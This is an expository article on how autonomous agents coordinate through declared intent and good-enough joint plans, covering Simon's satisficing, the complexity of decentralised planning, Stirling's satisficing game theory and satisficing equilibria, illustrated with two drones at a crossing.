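# Coordinating AI agents through declared intent and good-enough joint plans

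## Declared intent, joint plans and good-enough outcomes

When several agents share an airspace, a road or a codebase, what each one achieves depends on what the others do. An agent is a program, vehicle or person that chooses its own actions, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. A joint plan assigns an action or course of action to every agent. A joint plan is a conflict if the agents cannot carry it out together without harm or failure, as when two aircraft reach the same point at the same moment or two programs rewrite the same file.

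A central controller can prevent conflicts by giving every agent its orders. If there is no controller, or the agents wouldn't obey one, they have to coordinate among themselves. In one approach, each agent declares its intent by telling the others what it plans to do, and all of them accept a joint plan that is adequate for everyone instead of searching for the best one.

### Two drones at a crossing

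Suppose drones A and B, flying for different owners, approach the same crossing. Each can fly direct or take a detour, which would delay A by one minute and B by four. If both fly direct, they collide. Each drone has an acceptance limit, the worst result it will accept, which is a three-minute delay for A and a five-minute delay for B.

| A flies | B flies | A's delay | B's delay | Acceptable to both? |
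| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| direct | direct | collision | collision | no |
| detour | direct | 1 min | 0 | yes (least total delay) |
| direct | detour | 0 | 4 min | yes |
| detour | detour | 1 min | 4 min | yes |

Three of the four joint plans are acceptable. In the best one, A detours, B flies direct, and together they lose one minute.

The table describes a game in the technical sense, which needs only a set of agents, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every joint plan. A close relative is the game of Chicken, which Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, use as an illustration: two teenagers drive at each other, each does best by driving on while the other gives way, and both lose if neither does. The usual solution concept for a game is the Nash equilibrium, a joint plan in which no agent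 can do better by changing only its own action. Leaving aside plans in which the drones choose at random, the crossing has two: one drone detours and the other flies direct, either way round. The plan in which both detour is acceptable but is no equilibrium, since either drone could save time by switching to the direct route. (Whether good-enough choices are stable once agents have made them needs a theory of its own.)

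Knowing the equilibria is not enough for the drones to cross safely. A prefers the one in which B detours, and B prefers the one in which A detours. If each plays its part in the one it prefers, neither detours and they collide. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that agents can agree beforehand on an ordering of the equilibria, so that they all pick the same one. This works for robots from the same workshop, but two drones that have never met, and whose owners have never spoken, have no agreed ordering to use.

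### Why the best joint plan is hard to find

With four joint plans, anyone can read the best one off the table, but n agents with m actions each have mⁿ joint plans. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the totals for agents with only five actions each: 25 joint plans for two agents, 3,125 for five, 9,765,625 for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty.

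That count covers a single moment. An agent that acts repeatedly and sees only part of the situation needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do after every sequence of observations it might receive. Garrido-Merchán calculates that even with two actions and two possible observations, one agent has about two million policies for three time steps, and that the number for five steps has 103 digits.

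In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that planning is NEXP-complete for as few as two agents that share one reward but receive different observations. This means that no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, that is, in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. A single agent that sees the whole situation can plan in polynomial time. Their proof turns a floor-tiling puzzle into a planning problem. Each agent sees one square of an enormous floor and must name a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent has. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their policies both contain the same complete, legal tiling, so finding good policies is as hard as solving the whole puzzle.

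Much of the difficulty in that proof arises because the agents don't communicate. If communication were instant and used no resources, the agents could pool their observations and plan as one, and Oliehoek and colleagues cite a proof that such sharing is then optimal. They would still have to choose among m^n joint actions. In practice, communication takes time and resources, and planners for agents that don't communicate remain limited. According to *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), leading methods still have to reason over an exponentially growing number of joint histories, even when every action has a fully predictable effect.

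Even with faster computers, whoever computes the best joint plan would still need to know what each outcome is worth to each agent. B's owner may not want a competitor to learn that four minutes hardly matter to it, or which customer is waiting. An agent may also gain by misreporting these values.

### Settling for good enough

The idea of accepting a good-enough option instead of searching for the best comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes it as a rule for ending a search. The decision maker sets an aspiration for how good an option should be, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets the aspiration. The rule does not require a list of all the options or an estimate of what further searching might bring.

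Simon had worked out the formal version in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. In its simplest case, an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Simon tried the idea on two chess positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than a hundred because he was looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, not for the best move. The paper also extends the rule to groups. Each member i has a payoff V_i and a limit k_i, and an outcome is satisfactory if V_i is at least k_i for every i, so nobody has to weigh one member's minutes against another's. The three acceptable rows of the crossing table are exactly the outcomes that pass the equivalent test for delay, in which each member's delay is at most k_i.

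An obvious objection is that a rational agent would not settle for a satisfactory outcome when it could have a better one. In Simon's example, a house seller may find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory, but would surely prefer $25,000. His main reply is that the seller often can't choose between the two, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. That seems right, but somebody still has to set the lowest acceptable price. Simon shows that finding the ideal one takes nearly complete knowledge of future offers, and suggests that real sellers start high and adjust as they go. The limits of three and five minutes at the crossing are also simply given, but in practice an owner would have to choose them and could choose badly.

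Settling for a good-enough plan often makes the computation easier, but not always. *Multi-Agent Path Finding For Large Agents Is Intractable* (Agafonov and Yakovlev, 2025) describes a case of each. In multi-agent path finding, agents move along the edges of a graph from start to goal, and no two may occupy the same point or the same edge at once. Finding the quickest set of paths is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless a very widely held conjecture is false. Finding some set of conflict-free paths takes only polynomial time if every edge can be travelled in both directions. But the paper proves that even deciding whether a conflict-free solution exists becomes NP-hard when the agents take up space, as real drones do, and are modelled as disks that can block a neighbouring path while standing still.

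The NEXP result is a similar warning because it already applies to "good enough" plans. Bernstein and colleagues analysed the problem of deciding whether some joint policy earns a total reward of at least K. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) cites a proof that the same worst-case hardness extends to approximate solutions. Satisficing can let the search stop early when many joint plans are acceptable, as at the crossing, where three out of four are. When limits are tight and few plans are acceptable, it may not shorten the search.

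"Good enough" needs a stated test, and the literature on coordination uses several. The drones use a fixed limit, as Simon did. An agent can instead accept anything in a top-ranked set, such as its best three joint plans out of four, which requires it to rank outcomes but not to measure them. If the set is too small, the agents may have no plan in common, as would happen if drones A and B each accepted only their favourite. An agent can also score each option's benefits and drawbacks separately and accept every option whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, as in Wynn Stirling's theory, which calls the two scores selectability and rejectability.

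### What agents can tell each other

An agent can help others plan around it by reporting its state (such as its position and speed), its intended actions, or its preferences (how much it values each outcome). It can instead share its whole decision procedure, the program that turns circumstances into actions.

Engineers of connected vehicles already distinguish declared intent from joint plans. SAE International (2021), the standards body for vehicle engineering, separates sharing state, such as a vehicle's position, from sharing intent, such as its planned trajectory, and both from seeking agreement on a plan. CCAM Taxonomy's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), an entry in a glossary for connected driving, paraphrases an intent message as "This is what I plan to do." Receivers need not consent to the message or act on it. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that, under the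 SAE standard, the sender carries out its planned trajectory however they respond.

At the crossing, how well B can predict A depends on what A sends. If A sends its state, B knows that a drone is approaching but has to guess what A wants and what it will do. If A sends its preferences, B learns that a detour would cost A one minute and that A accepts up to three. This is enough to identify the best joint plan, but B still does not know what A will do, since A might fly direct in the hope that B gives way. If A sends its whole decision procedure, B could in principle work out A's choice. But if that choice depends on what A expects B to do, B has to model A's model of B, and so on. Oliehoek and colleagues note that this infinite recursion of beliefs is a problem for methods in which each agent models the others.

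Suppose A declares "direct". If B also flies direct, the two drones will collide. The detour would delay B by four minutes, which is within its limit of five, so B detours. To make this choice, B needs to know A's declared action, that two direct flights collide, and its own delay and limit. It does not need to know A's delays, limit or reasons. B does have to rely on A to do what it declared, because a false declaration could lead to a collision at the crossing.

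The saving grows with the number of agents. If ten agents with five actions each declare in turn, and each picks an action that fits the earlier declarations, they consider at most fifty options in total, compared with nearly ten million joint plans. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a related planning method called Joint Equilibrium based Search for Policies. It improves one agent's policy while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next agent, and continues until nothing changes. Holding the other policies fixed reduces a problem about many agents to a problem about one, and a declaration does the same for the agent that receives it.

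This procedure can produce a worse joint plan than the best one available. When A declares "direct", the drones lose four minutes instead of one, because B never learns how little time A's detour would have taken and A has no reason to mention it. The procedure can also fail outright. If B's limit were three minutes instead of five, A's declaration would leave B with no acceptable reply, even though an acceptable joint plan exists. According to Simon, an agent in that position can lower its aspiration or look for options it had not considered, such as hovering until A has passed.

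Vehicle designers therefore tend to treat declared intent as the norm and negotiation as the exception. *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) describes a design in which cars broadcast their planned trajectories at least once a second, and exchange requests, responses and confirmations only when they need to coordinate a particular manoeuvre. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) expect roads to carry vehicles with different levels of automation for decades. They argue that negotiation will not always be feasible on such roads, but that vehicles can still share their status and intent.

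### Traffic and convoys

The drones only need to stay out of each other's way, but many groups of agents need more from each other. AI researchers illustrate the difference with an example that Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, takes from Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate with the help of signs without being a team, whereas drivers in a convoy are a team because they have a common goal and cooperate to reach it.

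In Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, the members of a team such as a convoy all believe that the goal is not yet achieved, all want it achieved, and all know that the others believe and want the same. Any member that privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must make the others aware of this before it is free to drop the goal. Tambe saw teams fail without such a rule in a military training simulation, where his group's software pilots flew helicopters using coordination plans written for each expected situation. In one case, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. Tambe then gave the agents a general model of teamwork, built on joint intentions, so that they could reason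 about when they had to inform each other.

SharedPlans, Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's account of teams, does not assume any special joint state of mind. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) defines a group as having a collaborative plan when its members share a belief about at least part of the recipe for the action, each member intends that the whole action be done and that the others succeed in their portions, and there are individual or shared plans for those portions. Grosz and Kraus write that avoiding conflicting actions is necessary for this kind of collaboration but not sufficient.

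Their main example contains both situations. Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert jointly. For the dessert, they need a common plan whose details both know. For the other two dishes, neither has to know the other's full plan, but they cannot both use the one pan at the same time, so each has to watch for such conflicts and tell the other about any they notice. The conflict over the pan is like the one between the drones, except that Kate also wants the lasagna to succeed. She therefore has a reason to give up the pan, while drone A has no such reason to give way when it takes the direct route.

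## Theory: games that weigh benefit against cost instead of maximising

In standard game theory, Kate's wish for Dan's lasagna to succeed can be represented only as part of her own payoff. Wynn Stirling, an electrical engineer at Brigham Young University, thinks it should be represented outside her payoff. He and several colleagues developed satisficing game theory, in which agents weigh each option's benefit against its cost and can let their preferences depend on what other agents prefer.

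### Why maximising leaves out the group

In the classical game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, each player starts with a fixed ranking of the joint plans and does as well as it can by that ranking while the others do the same. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object that the ranking accounts for what other players may do but not for what they want. A player who cares about the group has to change its payoffs before play begins, which changes the game.

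The group could do the maximising instead of its members only if it acted as a single entity with its own ranking of the joint plans. Stirling (2011) points out in *Satisficing* that, by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, such a ranking cannot in general be defined from the members' rankings.

Simon's rule doesn't satisfy Stirling and colleagues either, because choosing a good limit seems to require knowing what is attainable, and finding that out takes the search the rule was meant to avoid. Among several agents, one agent's limit may also depend on another's. Stirling and colleagues therefore base their test of "good enough" on the everyday habit of asking whether a thing is worth what it costs, which needs no outside limit.

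### Two scores for every option

An agent gives every option u two scores. Selectability, p_S(u), measures how well the option serves the agent's aim, leaving cost aside. Rejectability, p_R(u), measures how much the option uses up in money, energy or exposure to danger, leaving the aim aside. Neither score can be negative, and each sums to one over the options, so the agent has one unit of each to share out. Mathematically, both are probability mass functions, although they don't describe the chance of anything. The agent accepts every option for which

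p_S(u) ≥ q · p_R(u)

where q is a number that the agent or its designer chooses.

*Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) illustrates the test with a buyer who rates five cars from one to five for performance, reliability and affordability. The performance and reliability ratings are combined to give selectability, and the affordability rating is inverted to measure cost, which becomes rejectability.

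| Car | Sum of ratings | Selectability | Rejectability | Accepted at q = 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0.133 | 0.067 | yes |
| 2 | 9 | 0.267 | 0.333 | no |
| 3 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.133 | yes |
| 4 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.200 | yes, just |
| 5 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.267 | no |

A maximiser who weights the ratings equally buys car 3. The test also keeps cars 1 and 4, but it rejects car 2, which has the same total as car 1 but isn't worth its price. A second rule discards any option if another is better on one score and at least as good on the other. This removes car 4, because car 3 is just as selectable and costs less. Stirling and colleagues call an option that survives both rules a satisficing equilibrium. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) uses the term differently, for an outcome in which each agent chooses one of its top k replies to the others.

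Raising q makes cost count for more. At q = 0.75 all five cars pass, at q = 1.6 only car 1 does, and above q = 2 none do. Stirling and Moon prove in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* that at least one option must pass whenever q is 1 or less. If every option failed, adding up the scores over all the options would give 1 < q, which contradicts that condition.

The philosopher Isaac Levi devised the test for deciding which hypotheses to keep, not which actions to take. It compares how probable a hypothesis is with how much information an inquirer would gain by rejecting it. Archibald and colleagues imagine someone with stomach pains who thinks indigestion is 80% likely, and food poisoning and an ulcer 10% likely each. An ulcer would matter far more than the other two, so the value of rejecting it is small (0.0625, against 0.3125 for food poisoning and 0.625 for indigestion). At q = 1,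 the person keeps indigestion and the ulcer as possibilities and rejects food poisoning. Stirling replaces truth with success and information with saved resources.

The agent still maximises, but it looks for the best set of options to keep instead of the single best option. As Stirling and colleagues acknowledge, the accepted options are the set A that maximises the sum of p_S(u) − q · p_R(u) over its members.

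The comparison depends partly on the alternatives, because the scores have to sum to one. If car 2, the most expensive, goes off the market, rescaling gives car 4 a selectability of 0.27 and a rejectability of 0.30. The buyer now rejects car 4, although nothing about it has changed. The comparison is therefore not quite intrinsic, the term Stirling and Moon use to mean that it judges an option only on its own merits.

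### Several agents and conditional preferences

For a group, Stirling splits each agent into a selecting self, which considers only benefit, and a rejecting self, which considers only cost. An interdependence function assigns a number to every combination of one action per self, and these numbers also sum to one. Two drones that each choose between two routes have four selves between them and therefore 16 combinations, while ten agents that each choose among five actions have about 95 trillion.

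No designer could write that function down entry by entry, so Stirling builds it from conditional preferences. A conditional preference is how one agent would divide its selectability among its actions if another agent put all of its own on a particular action. An agent can specify this in advance, without knowing what the other actually prefers. The designer then multiplies the preferences together using the chain rule of probability, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x).

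A Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities depend on which others, shows which pieces the designer needs. In Stirling's version, each node is a self, each arrow runs from a self to one it influences, and no path of arrows may return to its starting point. Archibald and colleagues draw a network for three agents in which one self depends on no other and each of the remaining five depends on exactly one. If every agent has two actions, this network requires 11 independent numbers, compared with 63 for an unrestricted interdependence function.

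The computational saving depends on the network having few arrows. Archibald and colleagues concede that the computation grows combinatorially if every agent influences every other, and that calculations on general Bayesian networks are NP-hard. They expect practical networks to be sparse, which is plausible for aircraft that meet two or three at a time but less plausible for a crowded crossing.

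Adding up the relevant entries of the interdependence function gives a selectability and a rejectability for every joint plan and for every action of each agent. The joint plans that pass the test form the jointly satisficing set, and the actions that pass for one agent form that agent's individually satisficing set. A joint plan is a compromise if it is jointly satisficing and every agent's part in it is individually satisficing.

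### The crossing with A ranked above B

Suppose a traffic rule ranks drone A above drone B, so that A's scores don't depend on any other drone and B's depend on A's. A assigns a selectability of 0.7 to the direct route and 0.3 to the detour. B distributes its own selectability twice, once for each route A might favour.

| If A favours | B's selectability for direct | B's selectability for detour |
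| --- | --- | --- |
| direct | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| detour | 0.8 | 0.2 |

B weights the two rows by A's selectability. B's overall selectability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31 for the direct route and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 for the detour. Let B's rejectability be 0.8 for the direct route, mainly because of the collision risk, and 0.2 for the detour. At q = 1, the direct route fails because 0.31 is less than 0.8, and the detour passes because 0.69 is more than 0.2, so B takes the detour.

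To do this sum, B needed to know that A ranks above it and that A's selectabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. It did not need to know A's delays, acceptance limit or rejectability. The 0.7 measures A's preference for flying direct, not the probability that it will.

B's decision hardly depends on the 0.7. With these rejectabilities, B rejects the direct route unless A puts its whole unit of selectability on the detour, in which case B's scores are equal for both routes and both pass. B should fly direct once A has left the way clear, but its rejectability still includes the danger of a collision that can no longer happen. The theory allows this to be fixed by making B's rejectability depend on A as well. If B's rejectability were 0.5 for each route, A's report would matter more, because B would accept the direct route whenever A's selectability for flying direct was below about 0.43.

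Scoring whole joint plans also requires A's rejectability. Suppose that it is 0.5 for each route and independent of B's.

| A flies | B flies | Selectability | Rejectability | Passes when q is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| direct | direct | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.175 |
| direct | detour | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| detour | direct | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| detour | detour | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

At q = 1, the only jointly satisficing plan is for A to fly direct and B to detour. Each drone also accepts its own part, so the plan is a compromise. It loses four minutes, three more than the best plan, because the ranking assigns the detour to B.

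### Compromise by lowering q

Group and individual tests can give different results. Stirling and colleagues construct an example in which one agent chooses between u and u′ and another chooses between v and v′.

| Joint plan | Selectability | Rejectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u, v | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| u, v′ | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| u′, v | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| u′, v′ | 0.02 | 0.20 |

At q = 1 the group accepts (u, v′) and (u′, v). Individually, the first agent accepts only u (0.68 against 0.60) and the second accepts only v (0.58 against 0.50). But the group rejects (u, v), the only pair both agents accept, so there is no compromise.

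The agents can then lower q. When it reaches 0.933, (u, v) passes the group test and becomes a compromise. Stirling and colleagues treat the size of the drop as a measure of how much the agents had to give up, but it can understate the concession. Here, (u, v) is worse for the group than (u′, v) on both scores. If the agents discard such plans, as Archibald and colleagues recommend, they must lower q to 0.84, where the second agent begins to accept v′ and (u, v′) becomes a compromise.

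Stirling and Moon prove that if an action is satisficing for one agent, at least one jointly satisficing plan includes it, provided that the group and the agent use the same q. The proof again uses a sum: if every joint plan containing the action failed, adding them up would make the action itself fail. As the table shows, the theorem does not guarantee that a single plan suits every agent. Each agent can also have its own q and a floor below which it will not go. If an agent reaches its floor and there is still no compromise, the negotiation ends in an impasse, although Archibald and colleagues note that a smaller group may break away and keep negotiating.

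Lowering q far enough always produces a compromise, since every option passes at q = 0, but that compromise can be a collision. At the crossing, the collision becomes jointly satisficing when q is lowered to 0.175, and by then each drone also accepts the direct route for itself. A designer who lets drones negotiate by lowering q therefore has to set a minimum q or remove colliding plans beforehand.

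The agents may also be left with several compromises. Archibald and colleagues suggest picking the plan with the highest selectability, the lowest rejectability or the largest difference between the two, and note that the theory is not designed to give a unique answer. All the agents have to use the same tie-breaker, or they can end up carrying out parts of different plans. To compute the set of compromises itself, each agent also needs every agent's scores, which is far more information than B needs when A declares its route.

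### Situational altruism

Conditional preferences let an agent be selectively unselfish, accommodating another agent's preference provided that the other will take advantage of the sacrifice. *A Satisficing Approach to Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (Stirling, Archibald and colleagues, 2008), which tests the theory on simulated aircraft, calls this situational altruism.

If the ranking at the crossing is reversed, A's preferences depend on B's. A favours the detour if B favours the direct route, and otherwise favours the direct route. A's selectability for the detour then equals B's selectability for the direct route. If B gives the direct route 0.9, A gives the detour 0.9. If B has other reasons to detour and gives the direct route only 0.1, A gives the detour 0.1 and has little reason to waste a minute leaving a gap that B won't use. If both drones always gave way instead, both would detour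 and they would lose five minutes in total.

Two agents cannot be situational altruists towards each other in this model, because each one's selectability would depend on the other's and the network cannot contain loops. A ranking therefore determines which agent goes first. The arrangement also gives B a reason to exaggerate how much it wants the direct route.

### Prisoners and ultimatums

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects in separate cells can each confess or stonewall. Confessing gets a suspect a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so maximising players both confess, although both would get shorter sentences if both stonewalled. Stirling and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments stonewall fairly often, even when they play only once and cannot communicate.

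Their version describes the pair of suspects by two numbers. The dissociation index d is the rejectability of both stonewalling, and is high for suspects who act independently of each other. The vulnerability index v is the rejectability of both confessing, and is high for suspects who will risk a long sentence in the hope of a short one for both. The two indices sum to at most one, and the remaining rejectability is divided between the two mixed outcomes. Stirling and colleagues reason that suspects who jointly reject confessing should both stonewall, and that in every other case both should confess. Both stonewalling therefore has a selectability of v, and both confessing has a selectability of 1 − v.

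At q = 1, the pair accepts joint stonewalling if v is at least d, and joint confession if v is at most one half. An individual suspect stonewalls if v is greater than (1 + d)/3, so when v = 0.4, each stonewalls if d is 0.1 and confesses if d is 0.3. The classical answer is the special case d = 1 and v = 0.

This shows that the theory can represent cooperation, but the cooperation comes from indices that the modeller chose. The formulas don't include the lengths of the prison sentences. The suspects also share both indices, so the model cannot represent a trusting suspect with a treacherous partner, which is the situation that makes the dilemma hard. Stirling and colleagues leave open whether people choose this way.

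In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Maximising players would settle on the smallest possible offer, but real people tend to make fair offers and refuse unfair ones. Archibald and colleagues allow only a high and a low offer. The proposer's intemperance index, τ, is its selectability for the low offer. The responder is certain to accept a high offer, and its indignation index, δ, is its selectability for refusing a low one, so its overall selectability for refusing is τδ. With the rejectabilities that Archibald and colleagues choose, at q = 1 the proposer offers low if τ is above 1/(2 − δ), and the responder refuses if τδ is above one half.

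| Intemperance τ | Indignation δ | Offer | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | low | accept |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | high | accept |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | low | refuse |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | high | refuse |

Every outcome is possible for some pair of indices, so observed play cannot be evidence against the model unless someone measures the indices separately. Archibald and colleagues do not claim that the model describes real people.

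The last row is odd, since the responder turns down a generous offer. It is reacting to the proposer's preference for low offers rather than to the offer itself, though Archibald and colleagues attribute the refusal to unreasonable indignation. A responder that saw the high offer before replying would accept it, because its conditional selectability for accepting would then be 1. The group test rejects this outcome, so it never counts as a compromise. Still, the responder does better by learning what the proposer will do than by learning what the proposer prefers, which is a point in favour of declared intent.

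### Where the numbers come from

Stirling and Moon write that no general procedure exists for constructing an interdependence function. They offer guidelines instead: decide what counts as benefit and cost, write down the local preferences that matter, arrange the factors so that those preferences appear in them, and delete irrelevant links. These guidelines leave a lot to the designer's judgement. In a program for robots that search a network of places, Archibald and colleagues give an unvisited place five times the selectability of a visited one, but they don't derive that number. At the crossing, the choice of 0.8 and 0.2 for B's rejectability practically determined the outcome.

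Classical theory does not compare one player's utility with another's, while Archibald and colleagues consider such comparisons natural and desirable. The comparisons are still difficult, because every agent has exactly one unit of selectability to share out. A drone carrying a transplant organ and a drone carrying a pizza may both report 0.9 for the direct route, even though a delay matters more to the first. The designer has to convey that difference through the ranking or the conditional preferences.

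### Whether preferences follow the rules of probability

Archibald and colleagues offer a theorem to justify multiplying preferences as if they were probabilities. They assume that agents may condition their preferences on those of others, that group preferences arise only from the members, that the order in which the designer combines information doesn't affect the result, and that no member must always sacrifice its own welfare to the group's. From these assumptions they derive the rules of probability. The central step involves combining the preferences of three agents. Combining the first two and then adding the third must give the same result as combining the last two before adding the first, so the combining function F satisfies F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is smooth, it must be multiplication, up to a change of scale.

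The ban on permanent sacrifice has a counterpart in betting. Gamblers whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can face a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Stirling and Felin (2016) prove in *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction* that an agent whose favourite action always makes things worse for the group is in a position with the same mathematical structure.

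The theorem's weak point is its assumption about order. *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence* (Stirling and Felin, 2013) gives the example of a manager whose preferences are independent and an employee whose preferences depend on the manager's. The theorem requires that the same joint scores could also come from an employee with independent preferences and a manager whose preferences depend on the employee's. Stirling and Felin accept that this requirement fails if the manager would never consider the employee's opinion. They add that the alternative description must exist in principle but need not be written out.

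The crossing is a doubtful case by this standard. The joint selectabilities imply that A would give the direct route 0.91 if B favoured the detour and 0.23 if B favoured the direct route. A drone that ranks above B and ignores B's preferences would give it 0.7 either way. The designer can still use the weighted average to calculate B's preferences, but the theorem does not require it for a strict ranking.

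### Whether ordinary payoffs could do the same

Economists had put concern for others into ordinary payoffs before Stirling's theory appeared. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* describes several versions. In John Ledyard's model, players value everyone's earnings as well as their own. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's, they dislike inequality, and in Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's, they care about the welfare of the whole group. The article also reports that people's choices change with the wording of the options even when the money at stake stays the same, which such models do not capture.

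Stirling and Moon dismiss redefined payoffs as "little more than a device to trick individual rationality". Archibald and colleagues argue more specifically that ordinary payoffs depend on what others do, so they can describe an agent that always gives way but not one that gives way only if the other wants it to. Their objection holds for the simplest games, but in a Bayesian game a player's payoff can depend on another player's private type, which can include what that player wants.

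The arithmetic at the crossing is also the same as in an ordinary expected-payoff calculation, except that the 0.7 has a different meaning. Suppose B is an ordinary maximiser whose payoffs are the four numbers in its conditional table, and it believes that A will fly direct with probability 0.7. Its expected payoffs are 0.31 for the direct route and 0.69 for the detour, so it detours.

Stirling and Felin concede much of this in their 2013 paper, which replaces the two scores with a single conditional utility for each agent. They write that once influence has passed through the network, each agent's preferences have the same structure as ordinary ones and suit any classical solution, including Nash equilibrium. If the theory stopped there, they say, it would be only a prelude to classical game theory, but they claim a group utility as a new contribution. The agents' preferences over whole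 joint plans combine into one function, and the group utility keeps only the part in which each agent chooses its own action. It therefore scores joint plans for the group without anybody imposing a common aim. A compromise must give every agent at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, and must also meet a minimum for the group.

This seems to be the strongest case for the theory, and it might matter at the crossing. If each drone counted the other's minutes as fully as its own, ordinary payoffs would lead both to prefer the plan in which A detours and the pair loses one minute. But the plan in which B detours would still be a Nash equilibrium, because neither drone could improve on it alone. Game theorists know this problem from the Hi-Lo game, where two players win a large prize if both choose "high", a small one if both choose "low", and nothing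 if they differ. Both should obviously choose "high", but both choosing "low" is also an equilibrium. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* argues that standard theory fails here because it cannot treat rationality at the level of the pair, and names Stirling's conditional games as one of the two most promising remedies. The other is team reasoning, proposed by the economist Robert Sugden, in which each player asks what "we" should do and then does its part.

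## Theory: when good-enough choices are stable, and how much agents must know

Agents can still abandon a joint plan that they all accept. If both drones at the crossing detour, each is within its acceptance limit. But either could save time by flying direct, and if both switch at once, they collide. Whether agents keep to the plan depends on what they do once they have an acceptable result. A maximiser will keep looking for a better one, but a satisficer may not. A joint plan is stable if no agent has a reason to change its own action while the others keep theirs. Theorists have defined "a reason" in several ways.

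### One of the best k replies

*Satisficing Equilibrium*, by the economists Bary Pradelski and Bassel Tarbush, defines "good enough" by rank. Each agent ranks its own actions by how much it likes the result when the others' actions stay fixed. It is content if its current action is among its top k, where k can differ between agents. A joint plan in which every agent is content is a satisficing equilibrium. If k is 1 for everyone, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Raising k can add equilibria but never removes any, so every pure Nash equilibrium is also a satisficing equilibrium for any larger k.

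An agent does not have to know its own k. If it examines any nine of its ten actions and picks the best of those, only the unexamined one can be better, so its choice is always one of its top two. The definition therefore covers agents that stop searching early for any reason.

Pradelski and Tarbush illustrate satisficing equilibrium with the 11–20 game, devised by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is therefore 19, which earns 39 shekels, and the second-best is 20, which earns 20. The best reply is to ask for one less than the other player, except that the best reply to 11 is 20. Both players cannot do this at once, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. With k = 2 it has three satisficing equilibria: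 both players ask for 20, or either one asks for 20 and the other for 19. Arad and Rubinstein's subjects also tended to ask for high amounts, which fits values of k up to 4.

In the same game, a second-best reply can earn far less than the best one. When both players ask for 20, each is making its second-best reply but earns 20 shekels when it could have had 39. If the test measured losses instead, a player would be content whenever its payoff was within a fixed sum of what its best reply would earn. The plan in which one player asks for 11 and the other for 12 would pass once that sum reached 8 shekels, whereas both asking for 20 would pass only at 19. The loss test therefore favors requests at the bottom of the range, while the rank test favors those at the top.

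### How often a stable plan exists

A counting argument explains why pure Nash equilibria are often missing. Suppose that ten agents have five actions each and random preferences. A given joint plan is a pure Nash equilibrium only if all ten agents are making their best reply, which has a probability of (1/5)^10. There are 5^10 joint plans, so the expected number of pure Nash equilibria is exactly one, and it stays one for any number of agents and actions. With many agents, the actual count closely follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events. A Poisson count with a mean of one is zero about 37% of the time, so about 63% of these games have at least one pure Nash equilibrium.

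Now suppose a plan is good enough if any one agent may make its second-best reply while all the others make their best. With n agents, the expected number of such plans is n + 1, and the chance that there are none is roughly e^−(n+1). Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the share of games without such a plan shrinks exponentially as agents are added. This result requires that the agent making the second-best reply not be fixed in advance. If the game's designer picks that agent beforehand, the expected number of plans is only two, and about 86% of games have one. A traffic rule that always makes the same drone give way has this drawback.

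If every agent has k = 2, the expected number of equilibria is 2^n. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 1,024 out of nearly ten million joint plans. The definition rules out almost all of these plans, but the agents still have to settle on the same equilibrium.

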